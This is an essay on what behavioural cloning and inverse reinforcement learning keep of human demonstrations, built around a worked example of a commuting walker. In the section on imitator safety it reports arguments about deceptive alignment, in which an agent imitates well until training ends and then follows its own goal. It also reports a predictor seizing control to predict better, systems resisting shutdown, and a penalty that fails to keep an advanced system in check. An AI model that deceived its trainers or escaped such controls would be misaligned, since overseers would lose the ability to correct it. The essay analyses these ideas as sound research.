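# What behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning keep of human demonstrations

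## Demonstrations and the two ways of learning from them

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns a skill from a record of someone using it. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to specify. Most drivers can steer a car down a road, for example, but hardly any could write out the rule that takes them from what they see to an angle of the wheel. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) sort the field's methods into two classes in their survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*. Behavioural cloning copies the recorded behaviour directly, as a mapping from situations to actions. Inverse reinforcement learning, or reward inference, looks for an objective that would explain the behaviour, which a machine can then pursue by its own means.

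The earliest work that Osa and colleagues cite for either method dates from 1964, though they take the name "behavioural cloning" from Bain and Sammut (1996) and "inverse reinforcement learning" from Stuart Russell (1998). The best-known early example of behavioural cloning is ALVINN, a small neural network that Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988. It had five hidden units, turned a coarse camera image into a driving action, and drove a vehicle across North America. The survey's example of inverse reinforcement learning is a four-legged robot, for which Zucker and colleagues used demonstrations to learn a cost function based on features of the terrain. The robot planned its footsteps by minimising that cost function, so it could use the same strategy on different ground.

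People use these methods for different purposes, and what counts as success depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone who infers a reward only to imitate well needs it to help the imitation, but doesn't need it to match what the demonstrator wanted. Someone who infers a reward to learn what a person prefers needs it to describe those preferences correctly. Economists and psychologists have long pursued this second aim under the name of revealed preference, and most of the argument over what the two methods preserve concerns it.

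### Terms and objectives

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations together with the action a person took in each. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) uses the word only for records that include the actions, and calls a sequence of situations alone an observation. A demonstration shows which action the person took, but not how likely they were to take it. If a driver who turns right at a crossroads 80% of the time does so in a demonstration, the record contains the right turn but not the 80%. The paper uses nearly the same example to distinguish imitation learning from knowledge distillation, in which one neural network trains on the full set of probabilities that another network produces. With people, the probabilities have to be estimated from many visits to the same crossroads.

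A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, written π(a | s) for action *a* in situation *s*. The dynamics are the rule by which actions change the state of the environment, such as how a car's position changes when the driver turns the wheel at a given speed. A reward function assigns a number to states or actions according to how much the agent wants them. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, usually with later rewards counting for less. The usual formal setting for the subject is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, dynamics, reward, a starting point and a discount rate. Its defining assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

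In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the term "planner" for what connects a person's wants to their actions. The planner is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it includes any biases and limits the person has. A planner and a reward function together form an agent model, which is enough to generate behaviour.

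The simplest planner always picks the action with the highest value. Since people don't, much of the literature assumes a soft-optimal (or Boltzmann-rational) planner, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. With two options, the odds of choosing the first over the second are the exponential of the first's value minus the second's. Equal values give each option a 50% chance, while an advantage of 1 gives the better option a 73% chance and an advantage of 3 gives it 95%. The planner therefore makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, list strict optimality, soft-optimal choice and the maximisation of causal entropy as the three most common assumptions about the planner. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy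 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the last of these the most popular formulation at the time.

The objective of cloning is short. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, write it, in effect, as

π_BC = argmax over π of E[ log π(a | s) ]

where the average E runs over the recorded pairs of situation and action. In words: of all the policies under consideration, take the one that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. Osa and colleagues add that this comes to the same thing as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's behaviour and the learner's, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The formula contains no reward, no planner and no dynamics. An ordinary supervised learner, of the kind that labels photographs, can do the whole job from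 the pairs alone.

Inverse reinforcement learning needs more inputs than behavioural cloning. Russell's statement of the problem, as Osa and colleagues reproduce it, starts from three inputs: measurements of an agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of the agent's sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. The task is to determine the reward function that the agent is optimising.

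The reward inferred from demonstrations depends on what "optimising" is taken to mean. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and still found that a large set of reward functions fitted it. Later work has mostly replaced this strict planner, or model of how reward leads to behaviour, with softer ones that allow for some suboptimal choices. Either way, somebody has to choose a planner before inferring a reward from the data, and the choice will be wrong to some degree. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how human preferences produce human behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

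Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say that cloning reproduces "how" an expert solves a task, while reward inference looks for "why". This is fair as a slogan, but an inferred reward explains why a person acted only if the assumed planner is roughly that person's planner. Osa and colleagues offer a more practical test, which is to look for the most compact description of the behaviour. When the behaviour is deliberate and aimed at something far off, a short list of goals plus a planning procedure may describe it fully. Often, though, the direct mapping from situation to action is shorter. The surgical robot that Osa taught to tie knots learned such a mapping, since a reward for a task like that would need a complicated, nonlinear form.

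### One walker, both methods

Suppose a person walks to work each morning either along a street or through a park. The park route takes 2 extra minutes on some mornings and 5 on others, depending on where the walker's bus stops. Over a long record, the walker chooses the park on 80% of the 2-minute mornings and 40% of the 5-minute mornings. The situation is the number of extra minutes, the two actions are the two routes, and the dynamics are trivial because both routes end at the office.

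The plainest possible clone is a table with one row for each situation. For the 2-minute row, the cloning objective picks the probability *p* of the park that maximises

0.8 log p + 0.2 log (1 − p)

and setting the derivative to zero gives 0.8/p = 0.2/(1 − p), hence p = 0.8. The same step for the other row gives 0.4. The clone has recovered the two frequencies, and it contains nothing else.

For the reward model, take the form that Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made standard, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Two features will do: whether the route goes through the park, with weight w_park, and how many extra minutes it takes, with a cost of w_time for each. If the walker is soft-optimal, then

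odds of taking the park = exp(w_park − w_time × minutes)

On 2-minute mornings the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, and on 5-minute mornings they are 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. Taking logarithms gives two equations:

w_park − 2 w_time = ln 4

w_park − 5 w_time = ln(2/3)

Subtracting the lower from the upper leaves 3 w_time = ln 6. So w_time = ln(6)/3 ≈ 0.597, and w_park ≈ 2.58.

With two equations and two unknowns, the fit is exact, and the reward model and the clone make identical predictions for the recorded mornings. Unlike the table, the reward model also gives the number of extra minutes at which this walker would be indifferent between the routes, which is w_park divided by w_time, or about 4.3. The absolute size of the weights means less, because a more erratic walker with stronger preferences would produce the same odds, whereas the ratio doesn't depend on how erratic the walker is.

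If roadworks lengthen the detour to 8 minutes, which never happened in the record, the model can still make a prediction. Every 3 additional minutes divide the odds of taking the park by 6, so the odds fall from 2/3 to 1/9, and the model predicts that the walker will take the park on 10% of such mornings. The table has no row for 8 minutes. A clone with no functional form has no basis for a prediction there, because the cloning objective covers only recorded situations and any probability would score equally well.

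The 10% depends not only on the idea of a reward but also on the assumption that each extra minute reduces the walker's reward by the same amount. If the reward fell in proportion to the logarithm of the minutes instead, two weights would again fit both frequencies perfectly, but the prediction at 8 minutes would be 21%. The record gives no reason to prefer either assumption.

A clone can also have a functional form. Logistic regression of the route on the number of minutes uses the same equation as the two-weight model, and it gives the same 10% without referring to what the walker wants. The agent model adds the assumption that the walker trades a liking for the park against time. This assumption is a reason to prefer that equation to others, and the extrapolation is only as good as the assumption.

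### Every fifth working day

So far the record has consisted of frequencies. Suppose someone now looks at the dates and finds that, in the 2-minute data, the street days fall on exactly every fifth working day. Chance doesn't explain this, because over ten weeks of 2-minute mornings, a walker who chose independently each day with 80–20 odds would produce a pattern this regular about once in 15 billion attempts.

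A clone that takes the calendar as an input, with a row in its table for each day of the five-day cycle, predicts every one of these mornings correctly. The two-weight reward model cannot use the date, so it gives the park a probability of 80% on every 2-minute morning.

We can measure the difference in bits. Each model's loss for a morning is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what the walker did. The reward model's loss is 0.32 bits on each of the four park days and 2.32 bits on the street day, an average of about 0.72 bits a day. The clone with the calendar has zero loss. The remainder is the predictable part of behaviour that an agent model fails to account for, and here it is about 36 bits over the ten weeks.

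The pattern has several possible explanations. The walker may take the street on that day out of habit, the park may close once a week for maintenance, or the walker may visit a relative on the street every week before work. In the vocabulary above, the habit would be part of the planner, the closure part of what the environment allows, and the visit part of the reward.

These explanations lead to different conclusions about what the walker wants. If the gate was locked, then the walker chose the park on every 2-minute morning when that was possible. The model's figure of 80% then understates the preference for the park on short detours, because it treats the effect of the locked gate as a weaker preference. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which mistakes about the options a person had were in some cases catastrophic for the inferred reward.

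If the walker was visiting a relative, the street days are evidence of something the walker cares about, conceivably more than the park, but the two-weight model treats them as noise. Habit is the hardest of the three to interpret, because it may reveal nothing about wants, or the walker may like having a routine. Armstrong and Mindermann report a related difficulty from earlier experiments, in which models that treated departures from the best action as random made wrong inferences about people who repeated the same departure.

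The record of routes and dates is consistent with all three explanations, and more mornings of the same kind would not show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann prove a far more general result, that behaviour alone never determines a unique reward. The clone reproduces the pattern without anyone having to choose an explanation. This is useful for predicting next week's routes, but less useful for predicting what the walker would do if the park opened all week, because that depends on which explanation is right.

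Clones lose some of what is in the demonstrations, and reward models keep some things that are not goals, although people often describe clones as keeping everything and reward models as keeping only goals.

If the clone's inputs do not include the date, it predicts 80% every morning and loses the same 0.72 bits a day as the reward model. If it has the date but can fit only a logistic curve, it does scarcely better, because a logistic curve can rise or fall over the weeks but cannot dip every fifth day. A model class can also be too rich. A table with a separate row for every date matches the past perfectly but has no data for tomorrow. Osa and colleagues warn more generally that the inputs and the class of policies must be able to express the behaviour, and that a more complex class usually needs more demonstrations.

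They also describe a case in which a clone learns a movement but not when to make it. A person walks around an obstacle that the robot's sensors do not detect, and the robot learns the detour and makes it even when there is no obstacle.

A reward model can keep the weekly pattern if it has a feature that marks every fifth working day. Suppose the weights favour the park by 4.6 on ordinary 2-minute mornings and the street by 4.6 on the fifth. The soft-optimal model then gives a probability of 99% to each choice the walker made, and the loss drops below 0.02 bits a day. The two original weights also have to change, because the walker took the park on every ordinary 2-minute morning.

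But a weight in a reward function represents something the agent wants, so a modeller who puts the pattern there is claiming that the walker wants to stay out of the park on that day. That is roughly right if the reason is the visit and false if it is the locked gate. The modeller could instead put the pattern in the planner, as a habit, or in the environment, as a closure. All three choices would predict the recorded mornings equally well.

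What either method keeps depends on its inputs and on the class of models it searches. With this correction, the difference between the methods is narrower than usually described. Keeping a regularity in an agent model requires someone to decide whether it is a want, a quirk or a constraint, while a clone can keep it without that decision.

Anyone can list the candidate features for the walker, but no such list exists for actual human behaviour, and this is where the disagreements begin. The first is over how much of people's predictable behaviour falls outside the agent models that researchers use, and whether that remainder reflects what people prefer or, like the locked gate, only affects what they do. The second is over which method gives better answers in situations that the demonstrations do not cover, such as the 8-minute morning, and under what assumptions. The third is over whether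 language models learn human values from text. Sun and van der Schaar describe the pretraining of a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next word of human writing, as behavioural cloning. If they are right, the largest behavioural clones are copies of what people write, and it is an open question whether a system that copies people's sentences also takes on their values.

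## The case for copying behaviour

People who favour copying behaviour first point out that a clone needs no planner, whereas anyone who infers a reward has to choose one without knowing how real people fall short of their goals. One way round this is to learn people's biases and goals together, which the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah tried in work he discussed in a podcast interview with Filan (2020). But in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2019) wrote that he had become less excited about that work because he doubted that anyone could infer human values fully enough for a very capable system to pursue them.

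Copying also keeps things that people don't think to mention. Someone who fetches a cup from the kitchen will usually step around the cat, avoid scraping the wall and close the cupboard. A reward for having the cup in hand leaves all of this out, and the missing terms are hard to add. Littman and colleagues remarked on how hard it is to set a penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork on the floor.

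Leaving something out of a reward also does more damage than leaving it out of a clone. A machine that maximises a reward with no term for walls will scrape the wall whenever this saves a second, while a clone that has learned the person's care imperfectly will scrape it occasionally. Shah made the related point that systems that follow instructions could infer human norms, which are probably much easier to infer than human values because most people pick them up very accurately.

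### What a reward function cannot express

A mathematical result gives some support to the idea that goals leave out part of what people ask of behaviour. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied rewards that depend only on the present step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state). They defined one kind of task as a set of acceptable policies, or ways of behaving, with every other policy unacceptable. A reward function expresses the task if every policy in the set has the highest value attainable from the starting state and every other policy has a lower value. They proved that for some sets, no such reward function exists.

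Their simplest interesting counterexample has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state. Suppose the walker also walks home in the evening, again by the street or the park, and only wants the two trips to differ. The states are morning and evening, and the reward function consists of four numbers, one for each route at each time of day. The four policies then have these values:

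park, then street: m_park + e_street

street, then park: m_street + e_park

park both times: m_park + e_park

street both times: m_street + e_street

The first two values have the same sum as the last two because both sums contain the same four numbers. If each acceptable policy is worth 10, the two unacceptable ones are worth 20 together, so at least one is worth 10 or more. No choice of numbers avoids this, even if the evening is discounted, because discounting shrinks both evening rewards by the same factor.

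Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, on which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable one. This makes some more tasks expressible, such as "Use the park at least once a day", which can be rewarded with one point for each trip through the park. The walker's wish for variety still can't be expressed, because the sums are still equal. The problem also arises outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of policies in small environments, 200 for each setting, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no reward function that expressed them. The expressible share fell as the policies within a set became less alike.

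Memory repairs the walker's case. If the evening state records which route the walker took that morning, a reward of one point for taking the other route is enough. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, describe a much more general repair, which lets the reward depend on the entire history. The reward for each step is then

u(history including the step) − u(history before it)

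where u is the utility of a history. This works for any preferences that satisfy the four classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which are the standard conditions for representing preferences by expected utility. The price is a complete memory of everything that has happened, and an agent with limited resources may be unable to compute such a reward at all. Learning one is also hard, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

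Memory isn't enough for some kinds of restraint. Suppose a taxi firm wants as many trips as possible, provided that complaints average no more than one a day. Plan A gives 20 trips and 1 complaint a day, and plan B gives 30 trips and 2 complaints, so the firm prefers A. If the firm instead runs each plan on half its days and a cautious plan, with 10 trips and no complaints, on the other half, it prefers the mixture with B, which averages 20 trips and stays within the limit at 1 complaint, while the mixture with A averages only 15 trips.

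This reversal violates the axiom of independence, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option not change which one is preferred. No single reward can therefore represent the firm's preference, even if the reward depends on the whole history. The usual fix is to keep a second reward for complaints, with its own limit. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives the exact conditions under which a single memoryless reward can express tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which depend on what an agent could have done as well as on what it did.

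These results support copying less than they first seem to. Suppose the walker goes out through the park on half the days and by the street on the other half, always returning the other way. A clone whose only input is whether it is morning or evening will learn a 50% chance of the park for each trip, so it will take the same route twice on half of all days. To avoid this, it needs the same memory that the reward needed. If the walker always goes out through the park and returns by the street, a simple reward can reproduce that too. The theorem is about using rewards to represent how much latitude a person allows, and a clone doesn't represent this either, since it copies a single policy. Copying still has a practical advantage, because an engineer who gives a clone the whole day's history can capture the walker's rule without having noticed it.

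Bowling and colleagues question whether a list of policies is a goal. If it were, pursuing a goal would mean little more than carrying out a policy somebody had already specified, which would take hardly any intelligence. They define goals instead as preferences over what happens. This definition excludes another of Abel's counterexamples, in which two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. It doesn't exclude the walker, whose wish for variety is a preference about what happens. In their framework that wish violates a fifth axiom, which they add to the classical four to guarantee a memoryless reward. People do have such wishes, so the violation seems to me a reason to doubt that memoryless rewards can adequately describe people, rather than to doubt the wish.

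### Copying a person who has goals

Much early writing on the risks of AI assumed that a very capable system would maximise some function over the long term. Such a system would have reasons to gather resources and to resist being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. Shah argued that intelligence alone doesn't imply this kind of maximising. A programmer can write an algorithm that selects actions without searching for the one with the best consequences. Imitation was one of his examples, since a copy of a person acts in the world without having been built to maximise anything.

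Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to the same online discussions, wasn't convinced. He argued that if the person being copied pursues goals, a copy that works in new situations must do the same kind of computation. For instance, predicting which way a walker will turn in an unfamiliar city may require planning a route to the walker's destination. A copy that can't do this fails to generalise, and Dai thought it would be more like a tool than an agent.

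Shah replied that people are only partly goal-directed and that a copy of a person is no more goal-directed than the person, which he thought was enough to justify the example. He also suggested that a goal borrowed from someone else works differently from a goal of one's own. If his assistant switched from pursuing X to pursuing Y when he did, it was never really directed at X and would have no reason to protect X from being replaced.

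The second reply depends on the kind of imitator. Another participant pointed out that a network trained while Shah pursued X, and not updated afterwards, would probably keep pursuing X after he had stopped. Shah agreed, and said he had meant a system that keeps learning from the person. When such a system encountered an unfamiliar resource, it could check whether the person would want it. He conceded that the imitation methods of the time would extrapolate somehow, and might take the resource, leave it or burn it. In the comments on his later essay, he called the status of imitation "not clear".

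I think Dai is right that a good copy of a planner has to plan, and Shah is right about how far that planning goes. If the copy is accurate, it plans towards the person's ends and stops where the person would stop. Its safety therefore depends on who is copied, and a faithful copy of someone bent on conquest would not be safe.

### Inherited faults and inherited limits

If the walker misreads the bus timetable every Monday, a good clone reproduces the consequences every Monday. Reward inference at least offers a way to separate the aim from the mistake, although only with the right planner. (A clone's own small errors can also accumulate over a long run, which is a separate problem.)

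Dai raised a larger version of this objection. People are open to manipulation, their values drift, they cooperate badly, and they aren't always trustworthy, so a system that relies on human behaviour or oversight inherits these faults. Shah answered that an explicit goal also has to come from people, and should have the same faults. Dai replied that the goal could refer to idealised people, or to values that somebody had worked out in advance, whereas real people might be corrupted before they thought of deferring to anything better. Shah accepted that such a goal could solve the problem, and that it wasn't clear whether a system without goals could. Defenders of copying have no good answer to this. They can say only that nobody has solved the problem of specifying an idealised person, and that a mistake in the specification could be worse than ordinary human faults.

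Copying is also limited by human ability, which is part of its appeal to anyone worried about powerful optimisers. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searched for ways to win and found a celebrated move that few human players would have considered. A perfect imitator of Go players wouldn't have played it. More computing power only makes an imitator a better copy of the same person, whereas a person with greater abilities gets better at pursuing their own ends.

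Defenders reply that a copy could reason for much longer than a person has time for, or run much faster. That would help with many problems, but critics point out that people also change as they work, and spend months learning new things. A copy of what someone does today doesn't automatically include their learning process, so running it for a simulated year may not produce a year's research.

### Whether an advanced imitator would be safe

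Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitator of humans would be unlikely to cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A system that took control and accepted extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and training pushes an advanced imitator to imitate people well.

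The historical half of this argument is weak. Nobody has ever been able to take total control, so we can learn little from history about who would decline the chance. The half about extinction is stronger, since even a tyrant needs subjects. The argument also assumes that the imitation remains good in situations unlike any in the record, and Dai's objection applies to that assumption.

Cohen and Hutter go on to answer six arguments that an advanced imitator would be catastrophic, several of them from informal sources. They deal with three fairly quickly:

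- David Krueger suggested that a learner might mistake human actions for optimal ones, because "achieve X" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would". They reply that the learner has to fit the whole record, in which people plainly don't act optimally.
- Gwern Branwen imagined a text imitator that continues its own output as a story about an AI takeover. They reply that a human author can't write a plan that would work in the real world.
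- Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a system able to simulate human planning must contain a planner. They reply that a planner only produces a plan, and nothing in the argument connects the plan to the means of carrying it out.

A fourth argument, from Paul Christiano, is that a predictor might take seriously the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are generating its data. It would then reproduce any well-timed "mistakes" those beings would insert to gain influence over our world. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings would need a description that picks out our world from all the others they might imitate. The predictor could use that description directly, and its explanation would be simpler because it left out the beings. Christiano claimed only that his argument might be correct.

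The other two arguments are the hardest to dismiss, because both start from something like Dai's point. One comes from an earlier piece by Yudkowsky. Predicting well sometimes requires deciding what to think about, as when a system predicts the next line of a mathematician's proof. The part of the system that makes these decisions has the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, so this part would try to take control of the world to predict better.

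Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part needs some model of what its choices do, and that two models would fit its experience: one in which its choices affect only the computation that produces the prediction, and one in which they also affect the outside world while that computation is running. The part would never have experienced such an outside effect, since engineers build computers to prevent it. The second model is more complex and explains nothing extra, so the part should settle on the first and never consider taking over anything.

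Yudkowsky's side could object that a system able to predict engineers already knows a lot about computers, so the wider model would require little extra. Cohen and Hutter answer that knowing how the world works doesn't tell an agent how its possible actions would enter into it, and that modelling this connection always requires something more, though they don't say how much. But even a small addition counts against a model that is no more accurate, and the goal in question lasts only until the prediction is finished. I find this answer convincing for a part of the system whose goal covers one prediction at a time. It is less reassuring about a part that somehow acquired a goal covering a long series of predictions, though there is no obvious reason why training for accurate prediction would produce one.

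The remaining argument adapts "deceptive alignment", an idea from Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019). Suppose training produces a network containing an agent with some goal of its own. The agent works out that it is in training and that poor imitation would cause training to change its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It therefore imitates people well until training ends, and then acts on its own goal. Its training record would look the same as an honest imitator's.

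Cohen and Hutter note that Hubinger and colleagues took their examples from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to obtain reward, and claimed only that deception might happen. They make two replies. First, the agent would need to believe that its world continues after each update to its parameters, and accurate imitation doesn't require this belief. Second, the agent would be useless during training, because another part of the network has to compute what a human would do and the agent only approves the answer. They say a rock could do that, so training should gradually replace the agent with something simpler or put its parameters to better use.

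The second reply is the better one, but it works best when the agent and the imitating part are separate. If imitating people requires planning, as Dai argued, the machinery that simulates human plans could also serve the agent's own plans, and it would stay in use during training. Cohen and Hutter discuss this case. They compare it to a network that learns to identify both images and music and then trains only on images, so that its skill with music fades. That seems plausible, but they don't estimate how fast the fading would be or whether it would finish before training did. They acknowledge that the argument depends on the network's design and isn't conclusive. Their replies show that nobody has made a good case for expecting deception from a pure imitator, but they don't show that it can't happen, so the "probably" in their title is justified.

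None of this covers a system that starts as an imitator and is then trained to maximise a reward. Cohen and Hutter regard long-term planners of that sort as a real danger. A common safeguard is to penalise such a system for straying too far from an imitator of trusted behaviour. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) examined this safeguard for an imitator that predicts a trusted person's actions by Bayesian reasoning over many hypotheses. They found that the penalty doesn't reliably control an advanced system, because the system can stay close to the imitator's predictions and still act in ways the person wouldn't.

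As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, much like the one Shah described when discussing unfamiliar resources. It has formal limits on how far its behaviour can depart from what the trusted person might do. But so far the method is computationally intractable, so any working version would have to approximate it.

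## The case for inferring a reward

Ng and Russell (2000) wrote that the whole field of reinforcement learning rests on the assumption that the reward, rather than the policy, is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition" of the task. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) quote this claim in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* to support inferring rewards from demonstrations.

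"Succinct" means a reward takes less to write down than the behaviour it leads to. "Robust" means the reward still defines the task correctly after something goes wrong, so a machine knocked off course can find another way to the same end. "Transferable" means the same reward defines the task elsewhere, as a liking for parks would in another city. Ng and Russell were describing their field's assumptions and hadn't shown that any of them are true of people. Robustness and transferability matter most when conditions change, but succinctness matters even for the original demonstrations, because a shorter definition should take fewer of them to learn.

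### From feature counts to weights

Take a reward of the same form as the walker's, with *d* features in place of two. Add up each feature over a demonstration to get its feature counts. The total reward a policy can expect is then

w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + w_d μ_d

where each μ is the policy's expected count of a feature and each w is that feature's weight. Two policies with the same expected counts earn the same reward, whatever the weights are.

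Abbeel and Ng built their 2004 method on this fact. Their learner looks for a policy whose expected counts are close to the demonstrator's. If the two lists of counts are within a distance ε of each other, and the weights have length at most 1, the rewards differ by at most ε, so the learner can do as well as the demonstrator without finding the right weights. According to a comparison in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025), the number of demonstrations this method needs grows with the number of features but doesn't depend on how complicated the demonstrator's policy is. The method requires known dynamics and a reward that is linear in the features.

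Usually many different policies have the same expected counts. Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed a way to choose among them in 2008. Of all the probability distributions over routes that match the demonstrated counts, take the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread out. Write p(τ) for the probability of route τ, f(τ) for its feature counts and f̄ for the average demonstrated counts. The problem is to

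maximise −Σ p(τ) log p(τ), subject to Σ p(τ) f(τ) = f̄ and Σ p(τ) = 1

Attach a multiplier w to the first constraint and λ to the second, and set the derivative with respect to each p(τ) to zero:

−log p(τ) − 1 + w · f(τ) + λ = 0

Solving for p(τ) gives

p(τ) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of the exponentials over all routes and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers now act as reward weights, and the solution is the soft-optimal rule applied to whole routes. Ziebart's method therefore has a planner too, which comes in through the choice of entropy.

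This form holds when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes depend partly on chance, the causal-entropy version that Gleave and Toyer describe replaces it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and daily activities, adds two conditions for road networks. The traveller must be certain to reach the destination, and no loop may be so attractive that Z becomes infinite.

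To find the weights, take the average log-probability of the recorded routes, which is w · f̄ − log Z(w). Its gradient is

f̄ − E_w[f]

or the demonstrated counts minus the counts the current weights predict. Each step raises the weight of any feature the model produces too little of and lowers the weight of any it produces too much of. The fitting stops when the counts match, which was the original constraint.

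Over 100 mornings of each kind, the walker goes through the park 80 times when it adds 2 minutes and 40 times when it adds 5, for a total of 120 park trips and 360 extra minutes. With both weights at zero, the model gives each route a 50% chance, so it predicts 100 park trips and 350 extra minutes. The gradient is the demonstrated total minus the predicted total, which is +20 for park trips and +10 for minutes.

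A step of one-hundredth of that size gives weights of 0.2 for the park and 0.1 for each extra minute, so the model now rewards detours slightly. It predicts about 127 park trips and 454 extra minutes, and the next gradient sharply lowers the weight on minutes. The weights settle at 2.58 for the park and −0.597 for each minute, the same values the two equations gave earlier.

### What equal counts hide

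Another person might take the park on the first 80 of the 2-minute mornings, get robbed there, and take the street on the remaining 20. If this person's 5-minute mornings match the walker's, both people have the same feature counts and so get the same weights. The model then gives each of them an 80% probability of taking the park on the next 2-minute morning.

The method discards such differences by design. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the loss for this kind of inference, in effect, as

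(best value attainable with weights w) − w · (average demonstrated counts)

where the value includes a bonus for entropy. The first term depends on the weights and the environment, and the record enters only through the second. With seven features, a thousand demonstrations reduce to seven averages, and any two people with the same seven averages are the same person as far as the inference is concerned.

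As with the weekly pattern, a modeller who thinks of it can restore the difference by adding a feature, in this case one that marks mornings after a robbery. A clone that takes the full history as input wouldn't need this feature, but it would need enough examples to learn the difference.

### How many demonstrations each method needs

Discarding so much helps because a few averages are easy to estimate. The squared error of an average over *n* independent demonstrations shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so for *d* averages one can hope for a total error of order d/n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that soft-optimal reward inference achieves this. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrations the person would produce and those the learned policy would produce.

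In the simplest case, where each action's outcome is certain and the demonstrator is soft-optimal for some reward in the class, standard large-sample theory puts the average error at d/(2n) for *d* features and *n* demonstrations. Ten features and a thousand demonstrations would leave an error of 0.005, or about 0.007 bits for a whole demonstration. In earlier guarantees, the error bound shrank only with the square root of *n*, so halving it took four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that no method can estimate the reward weights at a faster rate in this case.

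The theorem assumes that the features are known, that the learner has the dynamics, and that every change in the weights changes behaviour. It also requires a minimum number of demonstrations. If no reward in the class reproduces the demonstrator, the d/n term covers only the distance to the best reward available, and more data doesn't reduce the remaining error. The paper is purely theoretical and calls for experiments on how the results carry over to practical problems.

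Cloning can reach the same rate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a result by Foster and colleagues that the error is also of order d/n for clones whose log-probabilities are linear in *d* features, apart from the normalising term. So the method with the smaller class containing the demonstrator has the advantage. Leaving computation aside, reward inference is preferable when a short reward explains the behaviour but the policy is hard to write down directly, while cloning is preferable when the policy has a simple form that no reward in the class would produce.

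Moulin and colleagues test the first of these situations. Cloning theory usually assumes that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known and manageable class. They doubt this assumption, which may fail because people can be irrational, change over time and respond to things that weren't recorded. Their algorithm, SPOIL, relies instead on an assumption about the environment, that the value of each action under any policy is a weighted sum of *d* known features.

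SPOIL alternates two updates. It searches for the action values that score the recorded actions furthest above the current policy's choices, then moves the policy towards actions that score well under those values. It requires neither knowledge of the dynamics nor practice in the environment. The number of samples needed to come within ε of the demonstrator's performance is proportional to d/ε², however complicated the demonstrator is. Without the linear assumption, that number rises to order 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes sixteen times as much data.

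Moulin and colleagues ran their main experiment in a randomly generated environment with 500 states, 1,000 actions and 7 features. One demonstrator was the soft-optimal policy, which has seven parameters. The other was a three-layer neural network trained to imitate the first. Averaged over ten runs, SPOIL did well with both demonstrators, while cloning did much worse with the network, even though the network was in the class of policies that cloning could choose from. SPOIL also outperformed cloning on three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft.

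The main experiment's design favours SPOIL. The network was imitating a seven-parameter policy, so a clone restricted to seven parameters would probably have come close to that policy. The network's poor result mostly shows the disadvantage of searching a large class of policies when a small one would do. The environment was also designed to be simple. Moulin and colleagues acknowledge that the reverse case, a simple policy in a complicated environment, is not unusual and that cloning should do better there. SPOIL also learns action values rather than a reward, so its success supports the broader idea of using structure in the environment more than it supports Ng and Russell's claim about rewards.

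Reward inference can also need much more computation than cloning. Most algorithms propose a reward, solve for the best behaviour under it, compare that behaviour with the demonstrations, and repeat. Swamy and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of interactions this requires grows exponentially with the length of the task. With 4 actions and 20 steps, the exponential term is 4²⁰, or about a trillion. They propose starting the learner's practice from states that the demonstrator visited, which makes the number of interactions polynomial. In the worst case, however, the final policy's errors then grow with the square of the task's length.

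### One reward for every destination

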